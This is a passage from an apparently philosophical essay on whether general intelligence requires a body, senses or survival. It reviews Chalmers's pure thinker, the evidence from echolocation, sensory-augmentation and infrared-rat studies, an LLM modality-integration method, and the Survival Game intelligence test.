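Tan and Jaiswal also give the example of someone asking whether a banana is ripe enough to eat. The question can be answered in words, but they say that any explanation eventually depends on other people having eaten bananas of a similar colour without coming to harm. That is true. Most people likewise know which mushrooms are poisonous because they were told, though somebody first had to find out by eating them. The example therefore supports the second claim only in its weaker sense, in which the body can be someone else's.

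Tan and Jaiswal's other main argument is that, because there is no agreed test for AGI, a system will count as AGI only when enough experts are convinced. They predict that most discerning researchers won't be fully convinced until an AI system has successfully operated a robot for a long time in uncontrolled, real conditions. They point out that children know far less than an LLM but cope with the real world without anyone having to reboot or retrain them.

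A long trial of that kind would be more convincing than any exam, because the real world keeps producing situations that no examiner thought of. But a system could have general intelligence before anyone ran the trial, just as a person can be innocent without having an alibi.

In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop about combining neuroscience with AI, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Their main reason is that humans and animals are the only examples of intelligence that everyone accepts, and all of them have bodies. They also see a continuous evolutionary line from the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees to that of people. They suggest that a body may be needed to move from "simulated" general intelligence, which LLMs may already show, to "actual" general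 intelligence.

The fact that all accepted examples of general intelligence have bodies is weak evidence that general intelligence requires one. The examples are also all made of cells and need water, and nobody concludes that general intelligence requires water. When every example shares the same features, we can't tell from the examples which of those features matter.

Anyone who distinguishes simulated from actual intelligence needs a way to tell them apart. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but a simulated calculator gives real answers. If intelligence is like the storm, an LLM could behave perfectly and still not have it, whereas if it is like the calculator, a good enough simulation would be actual intelligence. Fellous and colleagues list features they consider crucial, including short-term adaptation, learning and memory. Researchers can test for all of these, and a system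 that lacked them would fall short whether or not it had a body.

Pothos and Widdows make the more limited claim that humanity's most distinctive achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories, require a body as well as language, invention, complex inference and self-awareness. Even if they are right about symphonies, this would not show that general intelligence requires a body, because most people who have general intelligence never write a symphony.

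### Could something think without any senses?

Many critics of LLMs seem to argue that language models do not think because they have no senses and genuine thought requires senses. Chalmers argues against the sense-thought thesis, his name for the claim that nothing can think unless it has at some time been able to sense.

To make the thesis as easy as possible to defend, he lets "sensing" mean receiving any input from outside, having any sensory experience or using any picture-like mental representation, and he includes the sense of one's own body. He then imagines a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never sensed in any of these ways. At first it thinks only about arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and then proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

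The idea has a long history. In the eleventh century the philosopher Avicenna described a man created fully grown and floating in the air, who can see nothing and whose limbs don't touch. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm his own existence. Chalmers notes that the man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he has the capacity to see and feel even though he isn't using it.

A pure thinker seems conceivable, since nothing in the description is contradictory. Chalmers says that if something is conceivable, it is possible unless there is a particular reason to think otherwise, so he looks for such a reason.

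Thinking may have a hidden nature, as water does. People knew water only as a clear liquid found in rivers before chemists discovered that it was H₂O. A liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different composition would not be water. Scientists might likewise discover that all human thinking involves some process that depends on the senses, in which case the pure thinker would only seem to think. Chalmers calls this activity "schminking". He doubts that the concept of thinking is so closely tied to humans, and says that schminking would in any case be on a par with thinking.

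Chalmers also considers theories that connect thought to sensory experience, the environment, the body or movement. Each theory has a weak version about some thoughts and a strong version about all thoughts. The weak versions are often plausible. For example, someone who has never seen colours probably can't fully grasp the concept of red. Only the strong versions would rule out a pure thinker, and he finds little evidence that the concept of two, for example, depends on the senses.

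A pure thinker would have a strange and limited mind. It could think about logic, numbers, causes and itself. It could suppose that something outside it was causing its thoughts, and speculate about the mathematical form of the laws of nature. But it couldn't fully understand "loud" or "dancing", and it couldn't think about Barack Obama in the ordinary way, because nothing would connect it to him.

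Philosophers disagree about how much conceivability proves, and Chalmers calls his case a brisk overview. Even if he is right, a pure thinker would not have general intelligence as researchers usually define it, because it would never face any situation, new or familiar. Its existence would show only that thought, not general intelligence, is possible without senses.

Chalmers's other imaginary being, the pure thinker/talker, is more relevant. It has no sight, hearing or touch, but it can take in language and reply. It could learn history and science by being told about them. It could also think about Obama, because the name reached it through a chain of speakers that began with people who had met him. This directly answers Harnad, because words can be connected to the world through other people's senses, as they are for anyone who talks about Julius Caesar. The thinker/talker would still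 have only a partial understanding of red, but unlike a pure thinker, it could be competent in many domains and deal with new questions.

Chalmers doesn't claim that LLMs are thinker/talkers. They might fail to think for some other reason, and he leaves those reasons aside.

He also asks whether senses improve thinking even when they aren't necessary for it. They often do in people. For example, picturing a problem can help with mathematics. The effect seems surprisingly small in LLMs. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without the ability to process pictures on standardised tests such as law exams, and the two versions usually scored about the same. But both had learned from an enormous amount of text written by people who could see, so the comparison doesn't show how well a model would do without anything learned from human senses.

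### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan agree with Harnad that symbols need a connection to something outside themselves, but they deny that this requires a body. Their argument goes as follows:

1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. Ma and Narayanan chose these four properties by comparing five established definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's.
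2. Motivation requires an agent to rank some situations above others. Symbols alone provide no ranking, so it has to come from something in the agent's environment. That environment can be digital.
3. Prediction doesn't even require grounding. LLMs predict text extremely well by learning its statistical patterns.
4. To understand causes, an agent must act and see what changes. It needs an environment with consistent rules, but not necessarily a physical one.
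5. To learn from experience, an agent needs a way to tell good results from bad ones and a method of getting more of the good ones. Programs already do this in chess and Go.
6. An agent without a body can therefore have all four properties, so intelligence does not require a body.
7. Three of the four properties require grounding, and none of the five definitions can be met by prediction alone. So intelligence does require grounding.

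The first premise is the weakest because its list of properties leaves out breadth. A Go program has no desires in the human sense, but it has a goal, predicts how a game will continue, learns which moves lead to a win and improves with practice. It seems to have all four properties, but it can only play Go. Ma and Narayanan's examples of successful learning are mostly specialised systems for games, protein structures and mathematical algorithms. They show that each property can exist without a body, but not that a single bodiless system could have all four across many domains.

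To fill this gap, Ma and Narayanan imagine an LLM agent that works on the internet. It keeps its memory in files, writes its own tools and must earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It might sell bug fixes or small programs, compare what each earns and do more of whatever pays best. A person transfers money for it and gets it past websites that block bots, but only follows instructions and contributes no ideas.

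The plan would be the agent's own even if a critic called the helper its body, just as someone who talks a visitor through making coffee supplies the plan. The agent would have to handle customers, prices and software it had never seen before, so success would be good evidence of breadth. It would also meet Conner's requirement, since every unsold program is feedback.

Ma and Narayanan deny that a body is part of intelligence or necessary for acquiring it, but they come close to accepting that having one is the easiest route. They expect that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, because it is hard to build a simulated environment that is both complex and consistent. They also accept that bodily experience may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition, although they deny that intelligence requires it.

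The disagreement is partly about how to define embodiment. Ma and Narayanan define it as being present in physical space, so a character with simulated arms in a simulated house has no body. Fellous and colleagues explicitly include simulated systems in their definition, and Tan and Jaiswal include virtual environments. All of them could agree about what the character can do and still disagree about whether it is embodied. The internet agent is a better test of whether they disagree about more than the definition, because it has no limbs, real or simulated.

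Some also argue that every computer has a body, since it is a physical object. Ma and Narayanan reply that the same program gives the same result on different hardware, so the hardware is not the agent's body in any important sense. Philosophers have not settled the matter. The University of Minnesota's *Can minds be disembodied?* announces a December 2026 talk in which the philosopher Hong Yu Wong will ask whether a mind that must be physically realised must also be embodied.

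### People born without arms or without sight

Experiments with people can test some of these claims. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that if high-level thinking depends on bodily experience, people who have lacked some of that experience since birth should do worse on the relevant tasks.

According to one influential theory, people recognise an action by unconsciously imitating it. When they watch a guitarist, they prepare the matching hand movements, which is how they know what the guitarist is doing. If this imitation is necessary, people born without arms should have trouble recognising what others do with their arms.

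Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, showed five such people videos of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar or cutting with scissors. Each video began as a clip about a third of a second long and got longer at every step, so the researchers could measure how much a person needed to see to recognize the action. All five did as well as people with arms.

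In a second experiment, the five saw only dots of light marking the joints of a moving actor. Compared with people with arms, three of them recognised significantly fewer arm actions than leg actions, but the other two did slightly better on arm actions. Vannuscorps and Caramazza took those two results as proof that vision alone could be enough to recognise actions, even from very poor images.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza later became less confident. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), they added three more people, making eight, and compared the eight with 27 people who had typical limbs. With ordinary videos, the eight again needed no more information than the others. With the dots, the seven who had legs recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions and 18 out of 20 leg actions, while the medians for the people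 with typical limbs were 14 and 17. The eighth, who had neither arms nor legs, did worse than them on both kinds of action. With ordinary videos of the same arm actions, both groups recognised more than 19 out of 20 on average.

So people can recognise an action they have never been able to perform, but experience of performing it seems to help when the view is poor. This fits the claim that a body is useful better than the claim that it is necessary. But the sample was small and varied. Three of the eight participants had no arms or hands, while one had typical, working hands a few centimetres below her shoulders.

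Studies of other body parts have had mixed results. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people born with facial paralysis recognise expressions efficiently, though they may have developed unusually good vision to compensate. In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether a hand was left or right. People born with one hand made more errors than people with two hands or people who had lost a hand later.

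Research on blindness tests what people can learn about a sense they have never had. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared what blind and sighted adults know about colour. The blind adults were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red, but both groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. They thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and gave similar explanations. They also made similar judgments about invented objects, so the blind adults were not just repeating facts they had heard. They had learned how colour works without seeing it, much as Chalmers thinks a thinker/talker could.

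Everyone in these studies had a body and several working senses. Together the studies suggest that people can do without arms or without sight, but they don't show that people could do without a body and all their senses at once. Even Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind in early childhood, could still touch, taste and smell.

Machines are the only practical way to test whether general intelligence can develop without a body, because nobody could ethically deprive a child of all senses to find out. LLMs are not a clean test, because people with bodies wrote the text they learned from. A better test would be a system that became competent in many domains without learning from anything people had written. Some Go programs have learned entirely by playing against themselves, but they can only play Go.

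## Learning to use a new sense

Chalmers argues that a being could think without any senses. But general intelligence requires more than thought, because it includes coping with new situations, and receiving an unfamiliar kind of input is one. Suppose an engineer connects a radar to a household robot that has only ever used a camera. If the robot never learns to extract any useful information from the radar, that seems like a limit on its generality, however well it sees.

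A critic who says that a general intelligence must be able to handle new senses could be demanding any of three things:

- **Having a particular sense.** The system must be able to see, for example, or hear.
- **Learning to use a new sense with help.** Somebody attaches the sensor, converts its signal into a form the system can take in and shows what the signal is about. The system has to learn to use it.
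- **Noticing a new signal unaided.** An unexplained input arrives, and the system has to work out for itself that the input carries information, and about what.

People lack many of the senses that other animals have. *Recent advances in photothermal nanomaterials for ophthalmic applications* puts the range of the human eye at 380 to 780 nanometres. Pythons can also detect infrared light, which has longer wavelengths. Many people are blind or deaf. So having any particular sense can't be a requirement for general intelligence. Learning to use a new sense is a more plausible requirement, and researchers have tested this ability in people, rats and language models.

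### Ten weeks of clicking

Most people can't echolocate, but most have never been taught to. In *Human click-based echolocation*, Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues (2021) taught 14 sighted and 12 blind people, aged 21 to 79, in 20 sessions of two to three hours over ten weeks. The participants clicked with their mouths and listened for the echoes. In the tests with real objects, anyone with some sight wore a blindfold.

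In one task they faced two discs, one above the other, and had to say which was larger. They began at 54% correct, hardly better than guessing, and finished at 79%. They also guessed in silence before clicking, and those guesses stayed at around 50% throughout the course, so the improvement came from the echoes of the clicks. In another task they had to say which of four ways a long board was turned. They improved from 38% to 69%, where guessing gives 25%.

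They also steered through mazes on a computer, which played recorded clicks and echoes for each position. The share of mazes they finished within three minutes rose from 62% to 94% over 14 sessions. The researchers then made the task harder and added mirror images of the mazes in the last two sessions. The participants did about as well in these as in the familiar ones, so they had not just memorised the turns.

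Blindness gave no advantage. The sighted group did better on some measures, perhaps because they were younger or because their two ears were more evenly matched.

Norman and colleagues also tested blind people who had echolocated every day for more than ten years. These experts were right about the discs 91% of the time from a metre away, whereas the trainees had started at 33 centimetres. The trainees caught up with the experts on the board task, and the sighted trainees finished the mazes faster than the experts. However, only three to five experts did each task, and they had not practised it.

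The trainees remained far behind bats, which can tell apart distances that differ by less than a centimetre. They chose wrongly about one time in five, although the larger disc was always 25.4 centimetres across and the smaller one between 5.1 and 22.9 centimetres. According to *The Flexible Action System*, experts with long practice may use echoes to control their speed and path when walking almost as well as sighted people use vision. It still recommends a cane to help detect obstacles on the ground.

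Three months after the course, all 12 blind participants said it had made getting around easier. One had stopped banging his head on an open cupboard door in his kitchen, while another found the clicks less useful in noisy places. The researchers did not train a comparison group in another skill, so a different course might have helped too. The benefit does not seem to come from better hearing in general. Thaler and Norman (2021) report in *No effect of 10-week training in click-based echolocation on auditory localization* that the training did not change how well blind people locate ordinary sounds.

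Critics of AI can use these results to answer the parity argument. If people fail at echolocation mainly because nobody has taught them, their failure isn't comparable to that of a machine that could never learn to clear a table. This reply is fair for echolocation, although no amount of teaching is likely to give people a bat's precision. But critics now need to show what a machine can't learn, as well as what it can't do, and the machine should get as much help as the people did. They had instructors, working ears and 600 attempts at the discs over the course, with someone telling them the right answer each time.

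### Sight through the skin and a belt that points north

Echolocation is a new use for the ears. Other experiments have given people information that their own senses could not detect. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues built a device that turned visual images into patterns of touch on the skin. König, Schumann and colleagues (2016), in *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, report that blind participants learned to recognise and locate objects with it. Later research on similar devices has shown that people learn some things very quickly, but that more detailed perception takes long practice and depends on people exploring with the device themselves.

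König and colleagues mention the objection that nobody using such a device really gains a substitute for sight, and that the skill is more like reading. A reader gets a story from marks on paper but still sees them as marks. Similarly, someone with a camera connected to their skin may still feel touches but have learned to interpret them.

The objection matters for whether these people see, but much less for general intelligence. Even if skin vision is like reading, it is still a good example of learning to use something new, because reading is also a flexible use of a signal that evolution did not prepare people for.

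People have no reliable magnetic sense either, although many animals do. The belt that König and colleagues used has a compass and 30 small vibrating parts. It vibrates on whichever side of the waist faces north. In *Beyond sensory substitution*, Nagel, Carl and colleagues (2005) trained people with an earlier belt for six weeks. They reported that the signal improved performance and that half of the wearers said the quality of their perception changed.

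König and colleagues had nine people wear the belt all their waking hours for seven weeks, and compared them with five people who trained their navigation without one. Eight of the nine wearers described a new sense of space. "Space is getting wider and deeper," one said in the sixth week. The wearers did not feel the magnetic field itself, and they did not do significantly better on a homing task, in which they walked a winding route and then had to return to the start while keeping numbers in mind. With so few people, the researchers could easily have missed a modest improvement.

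*Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (Schmidt, König and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment. After six weeks with the belt, 27 people explored a virtual town for two and a half hours while the belt indicated a virtual north. Another 26 people did so without a belt. When the researchers switched the belts off and asked everyone to point north, the wearers' median error was 80 degrees smaller. This difference is less impressive than it sounds, because the other group had never learned where north was, and a person pointing at random would be wrong by 90 degrees on average.

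The remaining tests are more informative. With their belts on again, the wearers pointed towards unseen buildings with a median error about 10 degrees smaller than the other group's, and their median time to reach a destination was about 44 seconds shorter. Schmidt and colleagues class these effects as small. Some of the advantage may have come from spending six weeks thinking about navigation, which the other group had not done. The researchers compared the wearers with other people and not with animals that sense magnetic fields, such as pigeons, so it is hard to say how far the belt falls short of a natural magnetic sense.

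### Rats that learned to find infrared light

Rats can't see infrared light. Thomson, Carra and Nicolelis (2013), in *Perceiving invisible light through a somatosensory cortical prosthesis*, gave six adult rats a way to detect it. Over about 25 days, they taught the rats to poke their noses into whichever of three ports had an ordinary light on, rewarding them with water. They then fixed an infrared detector to each rat's head and connected it to electrodes in the part of the brain that handles touch from the whiskers. The electrodes delivered electrical pulses that became more frequent as the infrared light got brighter, up to 400 a second.

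At first the rats poked the ports at random and sometimes scratched their faces when the pulses came. They took 26 days on average to learn to choose the port with the infrared light at least 70% of the time. Over their full training, their average score rose from 41% to 93%, compared with 33% for choosing at random. They also began to sweep their heads from side to side to find the light, which nobody had trained them to do.

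To check that the rats weren't seeing the light, the researchers ran some trials on two of them with the light on but the pulses off. The two rats' score fell from 69% to 8%, because most of the time they did not choose any port. The rats also seem to have kept their sense of touch. Of 76 brain cells recorded in two well-trained rats, 83% still responded when something moved the whiskers.

The new sense was coarse compared with ordinary sight. The rats scored above 90% when the ports were 90 degrees apart, but did much worse once the angle fell below 60 degrees. This was partly because the lights shone broadly and the detector picked up light from a wide area.

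The rats also had help learning what the pulses meant. In the early trials, the pulses began about a second before an ordinary light whose meaning the rats already knew, so they could learn that the pulses predicted the light. The trainers then gradually removed the ordinary light.

Learning speed also depends heavily on where the detector is connected. *Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function* (Thomson, Zea and colleagues, 2017) reports that rats took about four days to learn a four-choice task when the infrared detector's signal went to the brain's touch area. When the signal went to the visual area, rats that had already done the task with visible light typically learned the infrared version on the first day. A learner may therefore be slow only because its detector is connected in a bad place.

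Neuronline's *Augmenting the Senses* says that the brain's picture of the world can expand to include "arbitrary new sources of information". The word "arbitrary" goes further than the evidence. In the 2013 experiment, the signal was a single quantity that rose as the rat approached the light or turned towards it. LeCun's prediction is that nobody could learn to see normally through a scrambled optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. A brain might easily learn to use one new signal but never adapt to scrambling on that scale.

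Rats can learn to use a new sense, so this ability can't distinguish human-level intelligence. A machine that learned to use an infrared detector would match a rat in that respect but might be useless at everything else. General intelligence could still require the ability, just as driving well requires being able to steer, even though not everyone who can steer drives well.

### A language model with a new kind of input

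Engineers usually add two parts to a language model to let it take in something other than text. An encoder is a network that turns a picture or a recording into a list of numbers. A projector is a smaller network that converts those numbers into the form in which the language model receives words. Training a projector often takes a large number of examples paired with descriptions, and for many kinds of data those don't exist.

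İnce, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient Integration of New Modalities into Large Language Models*, tried to manage with far fewer. Their method has three stages:

1. They took a ready-made language model, the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and ready-made encoders for images, sound and video. They froze all of these, meaning that nothing inside them could change, and trained one shared projector on nearly 700,000 examples with descriptions.
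2. They trained another network, called a hypernetwork, to adjust the projector. It receives a few examples of one kind of data and produces changes to the projector that suit that kind. To give it practice with more than a handful of encoders, they rotated, reflected and shuffled the encoders' numbers at random, so that each version looked like the output of a new encoder.
3. For a new kind of data, they gave the hypernetwork as few as 32 examples, applied the changes it produced, and then trained the projector a little more on the same examples. The language model, the encoder and the hypernetwork all stayed frozen.

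The researchers tested the method on satellite images, pictures of galaxies, readings from motion sensors, and molecules. The system had already trained on pictures, so the motion sensors and molecules are the better tests. The strongest alternative was to train the shared projector further on the new data without a hypernetwork. For molecules, this alternative needed 512 examples to match the new method with 32. For motion sensors, it needed 2,048 to match the new method with 128. With around 10,000 molecules to learn from, the alternative did better.

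For both kinds of data, the scores measure how closely the model's descriptions match the wording of reference descriptions. A good score means that the model can describe a stretch of movement roughly as the dataset does, but not that it could use the sensor for something else, such as noticing that an elderly person has fallen. The blind people on the echolocation course, by contrast, were soon using their clicks to find doors and bus shelters.

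Engineers did most of the adapting. They found an encoder that already worked for the new data, supplied the descriptions and ran the extra training. İnce and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires enough raw data to train an encoder, and that some kinds of data may be too scarce for this. The hypernetwork did part of the adapting by producing a good starting point for the projector from the examples alone. The language model did none of it and was unchanged afterwards.

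Whether the system learned to use a new sense therefore depends on what counts as the system. If it is the language model alone, it learned nothing, and the projector is like an interpreter translating into a language the listener already knows. If it is the whole assembly, it learned something from 32 examples, while the rats took weeks. But that comparison favors the machine, because its encoder had already learned to pick out patterns in molecules or movement, while the rats began with meaningless pulses. The people on the echolocation course are closer to the machine's situation, because they were born with ears and a brain that could already process sound.

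The objection that the engineers did the work applies equally to the rats, since researchers chose the detector, where to place the electrodes and how fast they pulsed. But once the signal arrived, the rats learned by trial and error and discovered for themselves that they could search better by sweeping their heads. The language model did nothing comparable in its experiment.

### Are sensors only equipment?

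A common defence of AI is that sensors are equipment and not evidence about intelligence. Joseph Chen (not the Chen who led the *Nature* article) gives a version of this defence in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). He avoids Dreyfus's argument about the body by comparing people with AI agents that already have modules for perception and movement. He says that adding these modules removes a difference in perception and movement, not in intelligence, so how intelligent the agents are remains an open question.

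This is right about having a particular sense. The review of nanomaterials describes an experiment in which researchers used tiny gold rods to make the remaining light-sensitive cells of blind mice respond to near-infrared light. The signals reached the visual part of the brain, and the mice reacted to the light. The researchers had changed the mice's eyes, but it would be odd to say they had made the mice more intelligent.

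Learning to use a sense is different. The rats had the same detector and electrodes when they poked at random as when they were finding the light four weeks later. The people on the echolocation course had the same ears in the first session as in the last. The equipment stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from a change in the rats and people.

Someone who defines intelligence by learning, as Chollet does, could go further and say that using unfamiliar data is close to what "general" means. A system that can handle only the kinds of input its designers planned for, however many there are, is specialised in an important way. This argument is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the whole subject as a matter of hardware, but it supports a requirement about information, not about senses. People can learn to use new information without gaining a new sense. A doctor who can't feel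 magnetic fields can learn to read a magnetic resonance scan, and a colour-blind chemist can use an instrument that prints wavelengths as numbers.

### Noticing a signal without help

None of the experiments tested whether people or rats would notice a new signal unaided. The belt wearers knew that the vibration meant north. The echolocators had instructors, and the rats had an ordinary light to show them what the pulses predicted. Some people have magnets implanted in their fingertips, which tug near an electromagnetic field. *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* says that they describe the field around a power transformer as an invisible bubble, whose shape they can explore by moving a hand. These people discover a good deal, but they got the implants because they already knew what magnets do.

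Noticing a new sense without help is harder because the learner doesn't know which signal to attend to. Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors, and a machine has a new sensor that gives a reading for each door. The highest reading marks the right door 90% of the time. A useless sensor would have a 1 in 243 chance of picking the right door five times in a row. This sensor would have a 59% chance, which is about 143 times as high. Someone told to watch it could be fairly confident that it works after five correct picks in a row.

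Now suppose the machine has 1,000 unlabelled inputs and only one is the new sensor. After five doors, about four of the useless inputs will have a perfect record by luck, and the machine can't tell them from the real one. After ten doors, it's unlikely that any useless input will still have a perfect record, but the real sensor will probably have made a mistake by then too. So the machine can't just wait until only one input has a perfect record. It has to think of keeping count for every input, and then do it.

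Scientists discovered infrared light with thermometers, although nobody can see it. If a machine found an unexpected signal among its inputs and worked out what it meant, that would be strong evidence of general intelligence. But requiring this would be too strict, because most people never make such a discovery, and the people in these experiments did not have to.

Learning with help does belong to general intelligence, as long as the requirement concerns new information and not new senses. A fair test of a language model would give it the readings from an unfamiliar sensor as plain numbers, explain what the sensor responds to, and let it try things and see the results. If the model learned to find the light, its lack of an infrared detector would matter no more than a person's does. If it still failed after the explanation and many attempts, and also failed with other unfamiliar instruments,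 adding a detector would not solve the problem.

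## Surviving unaided for a long time

Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people are as helpless in most of the universe as a language model is on an unpowered server in the desert. Almost any human plan would fail quickly in the deep sea, inside the Earth's crust, in mid-air or at the centre of a star. People, like all animals and all AI systems, depend on a very specific setting.

Surviving on the deep sea floor is a useless test of intelligence, because a physicist and a toddler would both die within minutes. Running on a server without power is a useless test for the same reason, since the best model anyone could build would do no better than a broken one. A fairer test would be to give the server a week's battery charge, an internet connection and some money, and see whether the model could arrange its own electricity. Failure would then be informative, because a capable system could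 pass.

People stranded in a place where others live well face something like this fairer test, and they often fail it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a famous case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016). In April 1861 the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King returned from the north coast of Australia to their depot at Cooper Creek and found that the rest of their party had left that day. They were short of food. The Yandruwandha people, who lived in this dry region, gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be made into a kind of flour.

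Later the three men gathered and ground nardoo for themselves. They ate plenty of it but kept getting weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The full local method of preparing it makes it much safer, but the explorers had copied only part of that method. By early July Burke and Wills were dead. King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a search party arrived in September.

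The explorers were as intelligent as they had been in Melbourne, but they lacked a recipe for preparing nardoo that had developed over generations and worked even for cooks who didn't know why. They could hardly have discovered it by experiment in the time they had, because badly prepared nardoo fills the stomach and does its harm over weeks. King survived because he got help, which a test of surviving unaided would not have allowed.

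### Intelligence as staying alive

Some researchers nevertheless make survival part of the definition of intelligence. Fellous and colleagues suggest describing intelligence broadly as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a complex, changing environment. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, goes further and says that, biologically, "intelligence is the ability to survive."

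Dan Bruiger's reason is that our ideas of intelligence come from organisms, which natural selection shaped to stay alive. He argues that if a definition refers to neither people nor natural selection, only the laws of physics limit what could count as intelligence.

Bacteria are an obvious problem for a definition of intelligence based on survival, since they have existed for more than three billion years and some live in hot springs or deep inside rock. Bruiger accepts that they are intelligent. He calls all living things "tautologically successful" and therefore intelligent, and he says that a reflex is no less intelligent for being inflexible if it serves the organism. This is consistent, but it makes his definition useless for deciding whether a machine has *general* intelligence, since every microbe would meet it.

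Bruiger's own account of evolution also separates survival from general intelligence. He says that natural selection favours automatic behaviour suited to one way of life when conditions are stable, because such behaviour is reliable and efficient. General intelligence needs a lot of brain tissue, which takes a lot of resources to maintain, and he expects it to evolve only where conditions are unstable. If so, most species lack general intelligence because they don't need it to survive.

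Intelligent people can also be bad at surviving. Évariste Galois founded a branch of algebra and died at 20 after a duel. The duel may have been foolish, but nobody would say he had less general intelligence than everyone who reached 90. Requiring reproduction would be even worse, because it would exclude Isaac Newton, who had no children.

Fellous and colleagues' description is better than Bruiger's because it includes learning and a changing environment. But definitions that never mention survival also include both.

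### Goals of one's own

Another argument is that survival matters because it gives a being goals of its own. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word *autopoiesis* (self-production) for the way a living cell keeps making its own parts, including the membrane that holds it together. A cell that stops doing this soon dies, so food is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else wants. Nothing is good or bad for a server in this way. People make its parts and pay for its electricity, so it doesn't need to obtain either itself.

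Bruiger concludes that an AI system that isn't an artificial organism has no intelligence of its own, only that of its creators. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that for things to matter to an organism, it must regulate itself as well as produce itself, acting to escape conditions that threaten its survival. The biologist Johannes Jaeger applies this thinking to AI in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023). He says that organisms can set their own goals because they make themselves, whereas an algorithm gets both its environment and its target from somebody else. He considers true AGI extremely unlikely under the current approach.

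These arguments may explain why things matter to living beings, but they don't show that a system needs its own goals to be intelligent. A surgeon who removes a stranger's appendix is working for the stranger's survival rather than her own, and she is no less skilled for it. A hunger striker pursues a goal of his own by refusing to maintain himself. Bruiger's claim about creators is also hard to reconcile with Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion although none of its engineers could have. He could reply that Deep Blue was only a tool, but then the dispute is about whom the machine works for rather than what it can do.

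In a passage that Will Conner quotes on Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues accept that present LLMs do not form independent goals and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to start a task. They deny that general intelligence requires autonomy, and compare an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. According to Conner's summary, they add that intelligence and autonomy are easy to confuse because people happen to have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility.

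Conner thinks the oracle example avoids the objection. He says it is plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. Someone who believes this will deny that the oracle has *general* intelligence, so the example persuades only people who already agree with Chen and colleagues.

An oracle, which only answers questions, can come close to being an agent. A shopkeeper could ask it every morning what to do, follow its advice and report the results the next day. If the advice was good, the oracle would in effect be running the shop. It would still need a prompt each morning, but an alarm clock could provide that, so needing one doesn't disqualify it from general intelligence. It would be much more serious if the oracle's advice stopped making sense after a few weeks, because regular prompts wouldn't fix that.

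### The Survival Game

In *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose the Survival Game, a formal test modelled on natural selection. They imagine the members of a species queuing outside a room and going in one at a time to answer a question. Anyone who answers wrongly vanishes, and the species passes as soon as one member answers correctly. The score is the number who vanish before then, and a lower score means greater intelligence.

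Even in the survival game, surviving isn't the same as being intelligent, and bacteria are a good example. When a billion bacteria meet an antibiotic, one may survive because of a lucky mutation while the others die. The population passes, but with an enormous number of failures.

Zhan and colleagues look at how the number of failures varies across many questions of the same kind, and define three levels:

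- **Limited.** The average number of failures and its variance, a measure of how widely the numbers spread, are both infinite.
- **Capable.** The average is finite but the variance is infinite. The system can find answers, but some questions take it vastly more attempts than others.
- **Autonomous.** Both are finite, so the system is reliable enough to work without supervision.

The average number of failures can be infinite if long runs of failures don't become rare quickly enough. Suppose the probability of x failures is proportional to 1/x². A run of 100 failures is a hundred times less likely than a run of 10. But runs of 10 to 100 failures add about as much to the average as runs of 100 to 1,000, and those add about as much as runs of 1,000 to 10,000, so the average grows without limit. If the power of x is greater than 2, the average is finite, and if it is greater than 3, so is the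 variance. Zhan and colleagues use the powers 2 and 3 as the boundaries between the levels.

Because no real task has infinitely many possible answers, Zhan and colleagues treat the number of failures as infinite when it gets close to what blind guessing would need. This convention can mislead. In one of their tests, language models scored at the Limited level on multiple-choice questions with ten options, even though someone guessing at random without repeating a guess would fail only 4.5 times on average and never more than nine times.

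The AI systems also didn't make repeated attempts. The researchers had each system score all the possible answers, then counted how many wrong answers scored higher than the right one. Language models read a question and the beginning of an answer written by a person, and had to predict the next word. Every word that a model rated above the person's choice counted as a failure.

The simplest program for recognising handwritten digits was Limited, a better one was Capable, and a network designed for images came close to Autonomous. Systems for harder image tasks, web search and recommending products were all Limited. The language models, from 2024, approached the Capable level in beginners' programming and competition mathematics but were Limited in general knowledge and writing. Larger models did better, and Zhan and colleagues extended this trend to estimate that a model would need 10²⁶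 parameters to be Autonomous at general language tasks. They estimated that the chips to hold it would cost 40 million times what Apple was worth.

That forecast depends on counting failures correctly, and a model that predicts "large" where the text says "big" has not made a mistake that matters. Zhan and colleagues assume that finding one particular answer is harder by a constant factor than finding any good answer, and they say they have not checked this. Few people could predict the next word of a French law either, and the researchers accept that people may fall short of the Autonomous level in some tasks.

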